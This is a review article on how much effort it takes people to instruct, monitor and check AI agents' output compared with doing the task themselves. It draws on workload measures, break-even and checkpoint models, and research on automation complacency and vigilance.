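# Supervising AI Output Instead of Doing the Task: Effort, Attention and Skill

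## What supervising AI work involves, and how effort is measured

Supervising an AI system means instructing it, monitoring it, and checking and correcting its output, while remaining responsible for the result. This replaces some of the work of doing the task. Engineers encountered this kind of supervision decades ago in aircraft and power plants. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) described it as "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes" that otherwise run automatically. Large language models have since brought it to writing, programming and searching the web.

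In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) set a question for people trying out a browsing agent, an AI system that searches, reads, clicks and fills in forms on websites for a user. The question was how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they expected to visit four times in a year.

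Someone who does the job by hand opens the aquarium's website, finds the price of the passes and a ticket price for each member of the family, multiplies by four and subtracts. The arithmetic is easy, but the person also runs into details they had not considered: ticket prices vary by day, and Washington residents can tick a box to get separate prices.

Someone who uses the agent types the question, waits, and gets a figure. The agent has made the same choices along the way. It has picked a date, perhaps treated the family as non-residents, and may have estimated the youth price if it could not find it. The final figure need not show any of this. If the figure is wrong, it is a silent error, meaning a fault in an output that looks complete and triggers no visible warning.

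### The parts of supervising

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an analysis of agents that run with little oversight, makes the general claim that the labour of verification "does not vanish. It moves." This claim is argued rather than measured, and it leaves open whether there is less work after the move than before. Finding out requires knowing what the work consists of.

Supervising begins with specifying the task. The family's request has to include the ages and the number of visits, and ideally residency and the likely days, but someone who has never opened the ticket page has no reason to mention residency. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports much the same from 17 software developers who use coding agents, though the sample is narrow because 12 of them worked at the researchers' own company. The developers set standing limits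 before any task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and then planned each task with the agent. They could not always tell in advance how much detail to give, and some ended up spelling out the obvious, such as which programming language to use. Specifying also includes deciding which actions need a permission prompt, a request for the user's approval before the agent carries out an action.

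While the agent works, the user can wait or watch. Most agents produce an action trace, a record of their steps, reasons, sources and screenshots, which the user can follow live. The developers rarely did this, and instead cut tasks into small pieces and looked at the result afterwards. Permission prompts bring some of the user's attention back to the agent, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes an "approval fatigue" in which people keep clicking but stop looking closely at what they approve.

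The family can then check the figure in very different ways: they can ask whether it sounds plausible, read the trace, or go back to the aquarium's website and look up the prices. Reading the trace may reveal a non-resident price if the agent recorded it, but won't show what was on a page the agent never opened. The checking cost, which some authors call the verification burden, is the time and effort needed to judge whether an output is good enough to use.

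When users find a fault, it has to be repaired, and then they have to check the output again. The developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when an agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to review all of its code again because it might have changed other parts. One had given up on redirecting an agent mid-run and started over with a new prompt.

Somebody also has to decide when to stop checking. If the passes win by a wide margin, an error of a few dollars in the youth price changes the figure but not the decision, so further checking is no use. The same error could change the decision if the two options are close. The developers had settled for efficient checking over perfect checking, which seems unavoidable for anyone with a job to do.

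An older list, in the engineer Thomas Sheridan's *Automation*, divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. A user who catches the agent guessing at a missing price learns to look for guesses next time, so the first few tasks take more effort than the later ones. An hour-long experiment captures little of this learning.

### Load, effort, attention and skill

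Cognitive load, a term from John Sweller's theory of the 1980s, is the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. As *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues*, a meta-analysis of multimedia learning, summarises the theory, people can consciously handle only a few elements at a time, and even fewer when the elements are new to them, but long-term memory can combine several into one. Someone who has compared memberships before can treat "passes against tickets" as a single familiar problem, while a newcomer must keep track of the prices, ages, dates and discounts separately.

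Mental effort is the capacity a person actually spends, as felt or as measured. *Integrated learning*, a study of teacher education, likewise separates load, which stems mainly from the task, from effort, which the person invests in it. Two users may face the same forty-step trace, but the one who reads it spends more effort than the one who scrolls to the bottom. Many authors use "mental workload" for either idea or for both. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that counted 68 definitions of the term.

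In 1973, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described attention as a limited resource that people divide among their activities, and effort as the attention they allot. Christopher Wickens later proposed several separate pools of attention instead of one, which would explain why a driver finds it easier to listen to directions than to read them. On that view, monitoring an agent's written trace while answering email is difficult because both involve reading. Researchers use the term "complacency" when people monitor an automated system less because it has usually been right. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, so a complacent user whose agent happens to be right has not overrelied on it.

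Skill here means the ability to do the task unaided. Deskilling is the loss of that ability because a machine has been doing the task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities that checking requires, and that beginners may never build them. Losing a skill and never building it need different evidence, because a beginner has no earlier skill level to compare against.

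Each of these can change without the others. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, randomly assigned people to do short tasks either alone or with a chatbot. On the easy versions, such as naming one Olympic medallist, people took 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 seconds with the chatbot. Yet across all 24 tasks, the average effort rating was lower with the chatbot (1.74 versus 2.36 on a seven-point scale), and the drop was significant on 17 of them. AI can therefore make a task feel easier even when it takes longer. Conversely, Sandra Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, points out that people can find a monitoring job with almost nothing to do extremely taxing because it is boring.

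### The measures, and what each misses

Completion time is the simplest measure, and it is more useful when researchers break it down. Yu and colleagues found that people in the chatbot condition spent 48.7 seconds on the prompt and 37.6 seconds on the response. For a browsing agent, researchers also have to separate elapsed time from the user's own time, since a user may spend a ten-minute run waiting or give it only two minutes of attention between other things. Completion time also doesn't measure quality. Yu and colleagues removed wrong and poor answers before comparing the two conditions, which is fair for their purpose but means the comparison cannot show what consequences the errors would have had.

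For effort, the usual instrument is NASA-TLX, the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task they have just done. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, started from ten candidate factors and 16 experiments, some of them on supervisory control and aircraft simulation. They kept six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking and perceiving the task required
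- physical demand: how much bodily activity it required
- temporal demand: how much pressure the pace created
- performance: how successful the person believes they were, from good to poor
- effort: how hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to do that well
- frustration: how insecure, irritated or stressed they felt, as against content and relaxed

In the original procedure the person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributes more to workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight $w_i$, from 0 to 5, and with ratings $r_i$ from 0 to 100 the overall score is

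$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i .$$

A scale that isn't chosen in any of its five comparisons doesn't count toward the score. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings, a version known as Raw TLX. Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared the two versions and found the raw version more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, concluding that researchers seem to be able to use either.

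According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference, a leading venue for research on human–computer interaction, used the questionnaire. Its limits matter more for supervising than for most work. People fill it in after the task, so one rating has to represent a workload that rose and fell. Babaei and colleagues distinguish peak workload, average workload and the total accumulated over a task, and note that nobody knows how much each contributes to a rating. Supervising an agent may well consist of long dull stretches and a sudden hard decision, a pattern that a single number describes especially poorly. People also report some workload when they are only waiting. In two samples where participants did nothing else, the average scores were 12.0 and 14.8 out of 100.

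A less obvious problem is that the performance scale measures how well people think they did, and believing they succeeded lowers their workload score. A user who misses the agent's invented youth price and leaves satisfied will therefore report less workload than one who notices it and struggles to correct it.

Scores are also hard to compare between studies. People rate the same task differently depending on what they did just before it, and there is no agreed score above which workload is too high. A score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than 60, because the relation between workload and rating seems to be S-shaped. Researchers also shorten the form. Yu and colleagues used five items on a seven-point scale, so their 1.74 cannot be compared directly with a score out of 100. Comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable.

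Researchers can record physiological signals (heart rate, hormones, brain activity) and eye movements throughout a task without asking people how hard they are working. Eye tracking can show that a reviewer looked at the screenshot with the ticket price, but not that the reviewer understood it. The signals also disagree with one another. *Identification of Language-Induced Mental Load from Eye Behaviors in Virtual Reality* describes an experiment in which one index of arousal, taken from heart rate, rose steadily with stress while another, taken from the hormone cortisol, rose and then fell. Many researchers test such signals against NASA-TLX as the gold standard, as *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* reports. That is a problem if, as Matthews and colleagues (2019) suggest, workload ratings reflect people's perceptions of themselves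 and only loosely what the brain is doing. A third approach gives people a second task to do at the same time and treats any drop in performance on it as a sign of how much capacity the main task takes up, though the second task also adds to the workload.

Error detection is the measure closest to the purpose of checking. Researchers give reviewers outputs with known faults and count how many the reviewers find. The set must also include correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A detection rate doesn't measure how much effort the detection took, or how people behave when nobody has told them that their job is to judge the answer.

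Confidence ratings record how sure people are of their verdict. On their own, they are weak evidence of whether a check worked. They are more useful when compared with accuracy, because the comparison identifies reviewers who are wrong but certain and so will not check again.

The only direct measure of skill is how well people later perform without the AI. This requires a comparison group, or a record of how the same people performed before, and a delay long enough for any loss of skill to appear. Most experiments on AI assistance end far too soon for that.

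### Three comparisons

Studies that seem to disagree about whether AI saves effort have often compared different things.

Some studies, such as the chatbot experiment by Yu and colleagues, compare working with AI to working without it. They measure the net effect of having the tool, which combines the work the AI took over with the added work of supervising it. Someone who accepts the aquarium figure without reading further finishes first, so part of the time saved may come from skipping checks that somebody ought to have made.

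Other studies compare one checking interface with another, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did in their controlled study of two ways to display an agent's trace. All participants in such a study check output rather than do the task themselves. If a new display cuts a review from eight minutes to five, for example, it helps people who have to review, but reviewing is still slower than doing the task by hand in four.

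Only a comparison of checking with doing can directly show whether supervising is less demanding than doing the task. One group gets the aquarium question, and another gets the question with a finished answer that may be wrong. The researchers compare the groups' time, effort and accuracy. Both groups must reach a correct figure, because a quick glance always takes less time than a careful calculation. To cover supervising as a whole, the second group's total must also include specifying the task, waiting for the answer and making any repairs. Even then, checking can involve doing the task. Many participants in the trace study, who had a browser open, checked the agent's answer by doing the task again. Similarly, a parent who verifies the savings by looking up every price has done the whole original job in addition to making the request and waiting for the answer.

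## When checking costs less than doing: models of the trade-off

Supervising an AI system saves work if instructing it, checking its output and repairing its errors take less effort than doing the task, counting the harm from missed errors as added effort. Several published models are versions of a short formula that expresses this condition exactly.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a task takes a person $T$ minutes. Delegating it takes $s$ minutes of instructing the AI and $v$ minutes of checking its result. The result is wrong with probability $p$, and the check catches an error with probability $d$. Repairing a caught error takes $r$ minutes, while a missed error causes a loss of $L$ minutes, such as the time somebody later spends undoing the damage.

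The person always spends $s+v$. With probability $pd$ there is also a repair, and with probability $p(1-d)$ there is a loss instead. The expected cost of supervising is therefore

$$S = s + v + p\,d\,r + p\,(1-d)\,L,$$

and supervising pays when $S < T$.

Take an hour-long task that needs 5 minutes of instructing and 15 of checking. The AI gets it wrong one time in five, the check catches half of the errors, and a repair means doing the whole task by hand. Then

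$$S = 5 + 15 + (0.2)(0.5)(60) + (0.2)(0.5)L = 26 + 0.1L,$$

which is below 60 only while $L$ is under 340 minutes. The person saves 34 minutes per task on the clock, but one result in ten still goes out wrong, so the savings from ten tasks have to cover one missed error.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this limit the break-even defect cost and calculates it for an experiment in which management consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Using the AI saved time overall only if each wrong answer led to less than about 47 minutes of lost time, which is not much longer than the task itself. That loss often falls on someone other than the person who saved the time.

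Skipping the check is a third option. In the example, it costs $5 + 0.2L$ and is the cheapest choice when $L$ is below 210. Checking is cheapest between 210 and 340, and doing the task by hand is cheapest above that. If the check caught fewer than about 35% of errors, checking would not be the cheapest choice at any value of $L$. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives a similar result for readers of scientific papers, who can only choose between trusting a paper and ignoring it once checking costs enough.

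*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated most of these quantities for professional work. Its 220 tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, and graders preferred its work 39% of the time. But if an expert reviews each result and redoes every one that loses the comparison, the speedup falls from 90 to 1.12. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts, the speedup is 1.39. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, one attempt was slower than working alone, and repeated attempts more than doubled the time because each needed another review.

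Those win rates are for 2025 models, and a losing deliverable may still be good enough to use. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss nothing. Review time matters more for newer models. Lijo points out that even if every GPT-5 draft were usable, 109 minutes of review would limit the speedup to a factor of about 3.6. A model that produced perfect drafts instantly would barely raise that limit unless reviewing also became faster.

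### Human error and the length of the check

People also make mistakes when they do a task themselves, so comparing the AI with a flawless person makes supervising look worse than it is. If the person in the example would get the task wrong 5% of the time, with the same loss, the expected total for doing it is $60 + 0.05L$ minutes and the break-even loss doubles to 680 minutes. If the person errs at least 10% of the time, supervising is better however large the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also allows for mistakes when a person redoes the AI's work, which would lower the break-even loss from 680 to about 618 minutes.

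The catch rate also depends on how long the person checks. Lijo uses a curve from search theory,

$$d = 1 - e^{-v/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Catching half of the errors in 15 minutes corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 21.6 minutes. Another 15 minutes would raise the catch rate to 75%, and 15 more to 87.5%, so each extra minute finds less. The checking time with the lowest expected cost is

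$$v^{*} = \kappa \ln\frac{p}{p^{\dagger}}, \qquad p^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{L-r},$$

or zero if $p$ is below $p^{\dagger}$. With a loss of 340 minutes, $p^{\dagger}$ is about 7.7% and the best check lasts about 21 minutes. If a better AI errs 10% of the time instead of 20%, the best check drops to about 6 minutes, and 7.7% of results still go out wrong. A better AI would make this person faster but no more accurate until its error rate fell below 7.7%.

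That result depends on the shape of the curve, and it fails when a check can cover everything, as when a reviewer compares nine figures with nine lines in a company's accounts. A more robust result is that people who underestimate the error rate check less and miss more errors, whatever the curve. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers rather than people. When Lijo told the reviewers that 3% of drafts contained an error but the true rate was 30%, they checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of drafts. When they were told the true rate, they left no wrong figures.

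Huang and colleagues show that small differences between people can produce large differences in behaviour. In their model, a worker who becomes slightly better at checking AI output may switch abruptly from doing every task by hand to delegating every task to AI. The quality of the work can then fall even though the worker is acting rationally, because the employer loses more from an error than the worker does.

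They also fitted their model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI, and the fitted catch rate was 9%. But the clinician got only one more case right than the AI did alone, so the 9% estimate depends on a single case.

### How effort grows with the task

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, considers what happens to human effort as tasks get longer. Liang treats a task as $E$ small decisions, a fraction $\nu$ of which are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably infer what the user wants. In the aquarium example, the price of an adult ticket is routine, but only the family knows whether it will visit on weekends. Total human effort is

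$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E,$$

where the terms stand for specifying the novel decisions, checking, correcting, and splitting the task into pieces. The model rests on five assumptions:

- The decisions are roughly independent of one another.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share stays constant.
- Checking requires a person to inspect the output, so more output takes longer to check.
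- Users know what they want before the agent starts.
- The agent doesn't learn during the task.

Given these, effort grows in proportion to the length of the task, a step Liang calls "essentially bookkeeping". Liang then adds a second dimension, verifiability, which is how far software can check the output. This gives four cases.

| | Software can check the output | A person has to check it |
|---|---|---|
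| **Routine task** | Fixing an ordinary bug: effort stays roughly constant | Writing a standard report: effort grows with the amount to review |
| **Novel task** | Designing an algorithm that has a test suite: effort grows, but less per decision | Frontier research or product strategy: effort grows with both specifying and reviewing |

Better checking lowers the effort per decision, but in Liang's model effort still grows linearly, because a check can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the user wanted. Software could confirm that the agent multiplied the ticket prices correctly, but the family would still have to say which days it planned to visit.

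In Liang's simulations, effort per decision was 0.38 when 10% of decisions were novel and 1.99 when 80% were. With 30% novel, a more capable agent reduced it from 0.84 to 0.36. Effort grew linearly in every case because the assumptions built into the simulations guaranteed it.

For someone deciding whether to delegate, the effort per decision matters more than its linear growth with task length, because doing a task by hand also takes longer when the task is longer. Liang sets the effort of doing the task by hand at 1 per decision. An agent that needs 0.36 per decision therefore saves almost two thirds of the work, whatever the task's length, while one that needs 1.99 roughly doubles it.

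Several of the assumptions look weak for ordinary tasks. Decisions often depend on one another. For example, when the family mentions that it lives in Seattle, it settles the residency question for every ticket. Liang accepts that this dependence could greatly reduce the effort, and might make it grow slightly more slowly than the task.

A person also doesn't always have to inspect everything. Lijo calculates that if an error rate of 0.85% is tolerable, 352 consecutive drafts without an error justify dropping the checks, at 95% confidence. The number of drafts to check stays the same however much the agent produces afterwards, but the result applies only to the same kind of task.

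Liang thinks the assumption about learning is the most likely to fail. If the share of novel decisions shrank steadily during a task, specification effort would grow only logarithmically. Liang argues that this doesn't happen with current agents because they update only their context, the text they are working with. But an agent that keeps the family's address in its context doesn't need to ask for it twice, which already reduces the number of novel decisions.

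For novel tasks that software can check, Liang multiplies $\nu$ by a factor that reaches zero when automatic checking and self-correction are both perfect. Human effort would then vanish, but Liang says elsewhere that the work of specifying remains. The second claim is more plausible, because somebody has to decide what the tests should check.

### When checking is easier than producing

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives Sudoku as an example of a task that takes much longer to do than to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap to the time spent searching. Anyone who can recognise a solution could in principle find one by testing candidates one after another, and the checker skips that search. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether such searching can in general be avoided.

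Checking is not much easier than doing when a task involves little search. The obvious way to check a long sum, for example, is to add the numbers again, and Wei's announcement of the essay lists adding two 900-digit numbers among the tasks that are about as hard to check as to do.

Computer-checkable proofs are at the other extreme. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) notes that mathematicians already check AI-written proofs with tools such as Lean, and that programmers run tests on AI-written code. Lean checks every step, so the reader only has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Tests give a weaker guarantee because they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

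Web search includes both kinds of task. Wei mentions questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark for browsing agents, that require searching around 100 websites to answer but whose answers are easy to confirm. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that on most of the tasks it tested, AI models needed fewer tool calls to verify answers than to find them, and that the gap grew with difficulty. The paper measured models' effort rather than people's, on questions where a proposed answer can be checked against stated conditions.

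It is harder to check whether a ticket is the cheapest way to visit. The aquarium's website can confirm the price the agent reported, but the family can rule out a cheaper ticket only by looking for one. A commenter on *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about choosing the best fridge. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) separates judging a given item from listing every acceptable one, where nothing shows that an item is missing. A browsing agent is therefore likely to save people the most checking on questions with a specific answer that one source can confirm, and the least on questions about the best option or a complete list.

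Checking can also require as much knowledge as doing. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. The reviewer also has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning, whereas people who do the analysis themselves come to understand the reasoning as they work.

### Knowing when to stop

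In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion piece carried by the Kansas Press Association, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh argues that checking has no clear end point. People usually know when something they are making is good enough, but when they check something, they don't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners are more likely to miss rare threats than common ones because they easily conclude that there is nothing to find.

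In the example, 15 minutes of checking without finding an error lowers the chance of one from 20% to $0.1/0.9$, or about 11%, so the output may still be wrong. Lijo's formula gives a stopping time only if the user knows the error rate, the likely loss and how quickly they find errors. Few users know these, and people can even misjudge whether AI saves them time. Feigh cites a trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster.

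Because corrections need checking too, the $r$ in the break-even formula has to cover any further rounds of repair.

Feigh's contrast is weaker for some tasks. A writer can revise a report indefinitely, while someone checking nine figures against nine sources knows when they have finished. Checking is most open-ended when nobody can list where the errors might be.

### How often to interrupt an agent

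With a browsing agent that takes many steps, the user also has to decide when to check. If the user checks only at the end, everything since an early mistake may have to be redone, but checking every step can take as long as doing the task by hand. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2026) built a model of this choice after watching eight people supervise agents. The participants usually checked the final result, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

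In the model, step $m$ goes right with probability $\pi_m$, and one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. If each kind of action always takes the same time, the expected time to finish is

$$C(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{ij}V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_{i,m-1}(1-\pi_m)\big[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\big].$$

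Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that every step from $i+1$ to $j$ is right, and $V(k)$ is the shortest expected time to finish from step $k$. The sum covers every possible position of the first error. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the best checkpoints. In a five-step example whose first two steps are the least reliable, it places checks after steps 2 and 3, and the last two steps run without a check between them.

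Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community, using simulated agents with fixed speeds and errors. The tasks were filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing images (12 steps) and playing the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). Each participant did each kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end, and also did one trial without an error.

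With the checkpoints, average completion time fell 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints, and 63% agreed that the checkpoints reduced the cognitive burden.

These results reflect waiting time more than human work. The agent's execution took 78% of the total time, and confirming and diagnosing took 22%. With the checkpoints, participants spent more time confirming, but less time diagnosing and less time waiting for the agent to redo steps. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would save less of their own time, and the checkpoints would interrupt them more often.

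The test also favoured early checks, because six of every seven trials contained an error. About two thirds of runs would contain one at the step accuracies used in the model, which reflect the agents of the time. More reliable agents would need fewer checkpoints. Finally, in the model a check always finds the error, but the first eight participants failed to identify an error in 5 of their 40 trials.

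### Checking as the scarce input

If producing work takes almost no time, the time available for checking limits how much of it people can use. In the hour-long example, supervising takes 26 minutes, so a person can complete about 18 tasks in an eight-hour day instead of 8. If the AI never erred but the person still checked its work, the limit would be 24. A faster AI would not change either figure.

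*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this argument to the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the task is the reviewer's wage, multiplied by the time until the outcome reveals whether the work was right, and divided by the reviewer's experience. That time may be milliseconds for some errors caught by a compiler, or years for a bad investment. The paper is the unnamed "MIT study" in Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, though the sentences quoted there appear in an MIT Sloan summary, Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*.

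The gap between what agents can do cheaply and what people can afford to verify then widens, and firms have a reason to use unverified work. Experienced reviewers check faster but also cost more, so they don't necessarily close the gap.

The model is theoretical and does not measure how large the gap is. Part of its conclusion follows from its definitions. Catalini and colleagues count any check that software can perform, such as running a unit test, as execution, so only checks that need people count as verification. Their verification cost also differs from $v$ in the break-even formula. A decision that takes an hour to review can still have a very high verification cost in their model if a mistake would stay hidden for years.

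The amount of checking needed also grows with the number of people who rely on a result. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) argues that in research, an author structures an argument once, but each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If ten colleagues each spend 15 minutes checking the same AI-written report, they spend 150 minutes in total.

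A second AI could do some of the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may miss the kinds of errors the first one makes. In the worked example, the person misses errors in 10% of results. An AI reviewer that independently caught half of all errors would cut that to 5%, but one that caught only the errors the person would have found would leave it at 10%.

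## What earlier automation showed: monitoring, complacency and machine translation

The break-even formula requires an estimate of the catch rate $d$. Psychologists began measuring rates of this kind with radar operators during the Second World War, and others later studied pilots, plant operators and baggage screeners. Much of what researchers now expect from people who supervise AI comes from this work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, draws on it to explain why human control is difficult. Other researchers studied translators who correct machine output, a task that resembles editing a chatbot's draft much more than watching a radar screen does.

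### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked what happens to the operators of an industrial plant once computers run most of it. The argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator mostly has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After a long period of only watching, the first may perform like the second. Takeovers also happen when something has gone wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary running.
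3. Taking over requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this.
4. People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge puts the limit at about half an hour, even for someone highly motivated. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
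5. The computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more into account. The operator therefore can't check them in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" and that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

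The second and fourth steps rest on experiments, and the others mostly on reasoning about industrial plants. The fifth is the least convincing for AI output. Checking an answer is often much faster than finding it, as with a Sudoku, and the aquarium figure doesn't change while the family looks up the prices. The step applies better to an agent that clicks through a checkout in a few seconds.

Bainbridge also mentions an experiment from 1980 in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators kept making the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their workload.

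Bainbridge also worried that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Mitchell and colleagues now argue that AI agents similarly weaken the people who oversee them.

### Responsibility without authority

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, considered a hypothetical computer adviser that prompts the user for data and proposes a solution, which the user accepts or rejects. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to overrule the machine. But if a mistaken override would have serious enough consequences, the user may never overrule it. The machine's proposals then determine the decisions in practice, while the user remains responsible for them. Or the user may reject everything the machine proposes, perhaps after finding reasons to call it unreliable. Woods calls this a double bind.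 People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually avoid it because they hand over responsibility along with the decision.

The adviser was a thought experiment, but Woods cites reports of the same bind with earlier decision aids that didn't use AI. Chatbot users have more choices than Woods's user. They can edit the answer, ask for its source or request another attempt. This eases the bind, but they are still responsible.

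Woods also asked how well people can filter out a machine's bad solutions, and found that researchers knew very little about it. One suggestion was to consider separately how well a person can tell right solutions from wrong ones and how much evidence the person needs before rejecting one. Two reviewers may miss the same number of errors, one because they can't recognise them and the other because they notice something odd but let it pass. More training might help the first, but the second may only need permission to send work back.

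Repairing a bad solution can take as much work as doing the whole task. Woods quotes an account of chip designers whose software laid out a circuit but left five wires unconnected. The engineer, who didn't know why the program had placed the other parts where it did, had to think through the entire problem again.

### Watching as work

Researchers long thought that watching for rare events was dull but undemanding, and that people missed more over time because they were understimulated. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested a related idea, that the monotony makes people withdraw their attention, in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*.

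Sixty-four students acted as quality inspectors for 50 minutes. An image of a part, made up of three dots in a row, flashed every three seconds for a fifth of a second. In one image out of 20, an outer dot was slightly too far from the middle one, which meant the part was damaged. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The other half pressed it for each good part, a routine that was supposed to make them more mindless.

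Detection declined over the session in both groups. Both gave almost identical NASA-TLX workload ratings near the upper end of the scale, far above those of other students who sorted playing cards. Students who had simply stopped trying should have found the work easy, especially in the routine version. The inspection groups also reported more worry and distress than the card sorters. The card sorting lasted only four minutes, which makes that comparison less fair but doesn't affect the comparison between the two inspection groups.

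*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews behavioural, neural and questionnaire evidence that supports the claim in its title. This means that watching an agent for an hour is not a rest, even if the agent never needs help.

These findings carry over to live monitoring better than to checking finished work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that quickly disappear, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A generated report also stays available, so its reader can take a break and reread a page.

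### Complacency and losing track

A person can also monitor too little because other work seems more urgent. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Many users of browsing agents are in this position, since much of an agent's appeal is that they can do something else while it runs.

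Checking less can be a reasonable way to save effort, as the break-even formula shows, but Feigh, in the Kansas Press Association piece, adds that motivation is also a problem. Making something produces visible progress, while a check that finds nothing wrong can feel like wasted time.

People who have stopped paying attention find it harder to step in. Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is happening around them "situation awareness", and its loss under automation the "out-of-the-loop" problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People who kept more control during the task lost less awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from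 actively processing information to passively receiving it.

Memory research supports this explanation. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found people remember what they produced themselves far better than what they only read. A parent who works through the ticket page will probably remember that prices vary by day, while one who reads the agent's summary may not.

A 2014 meta-analysis tested whether such problems grow as machines do more. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The stages of work were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation was higher if the machine did more at a given stage or also took on later stages. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1.

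| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

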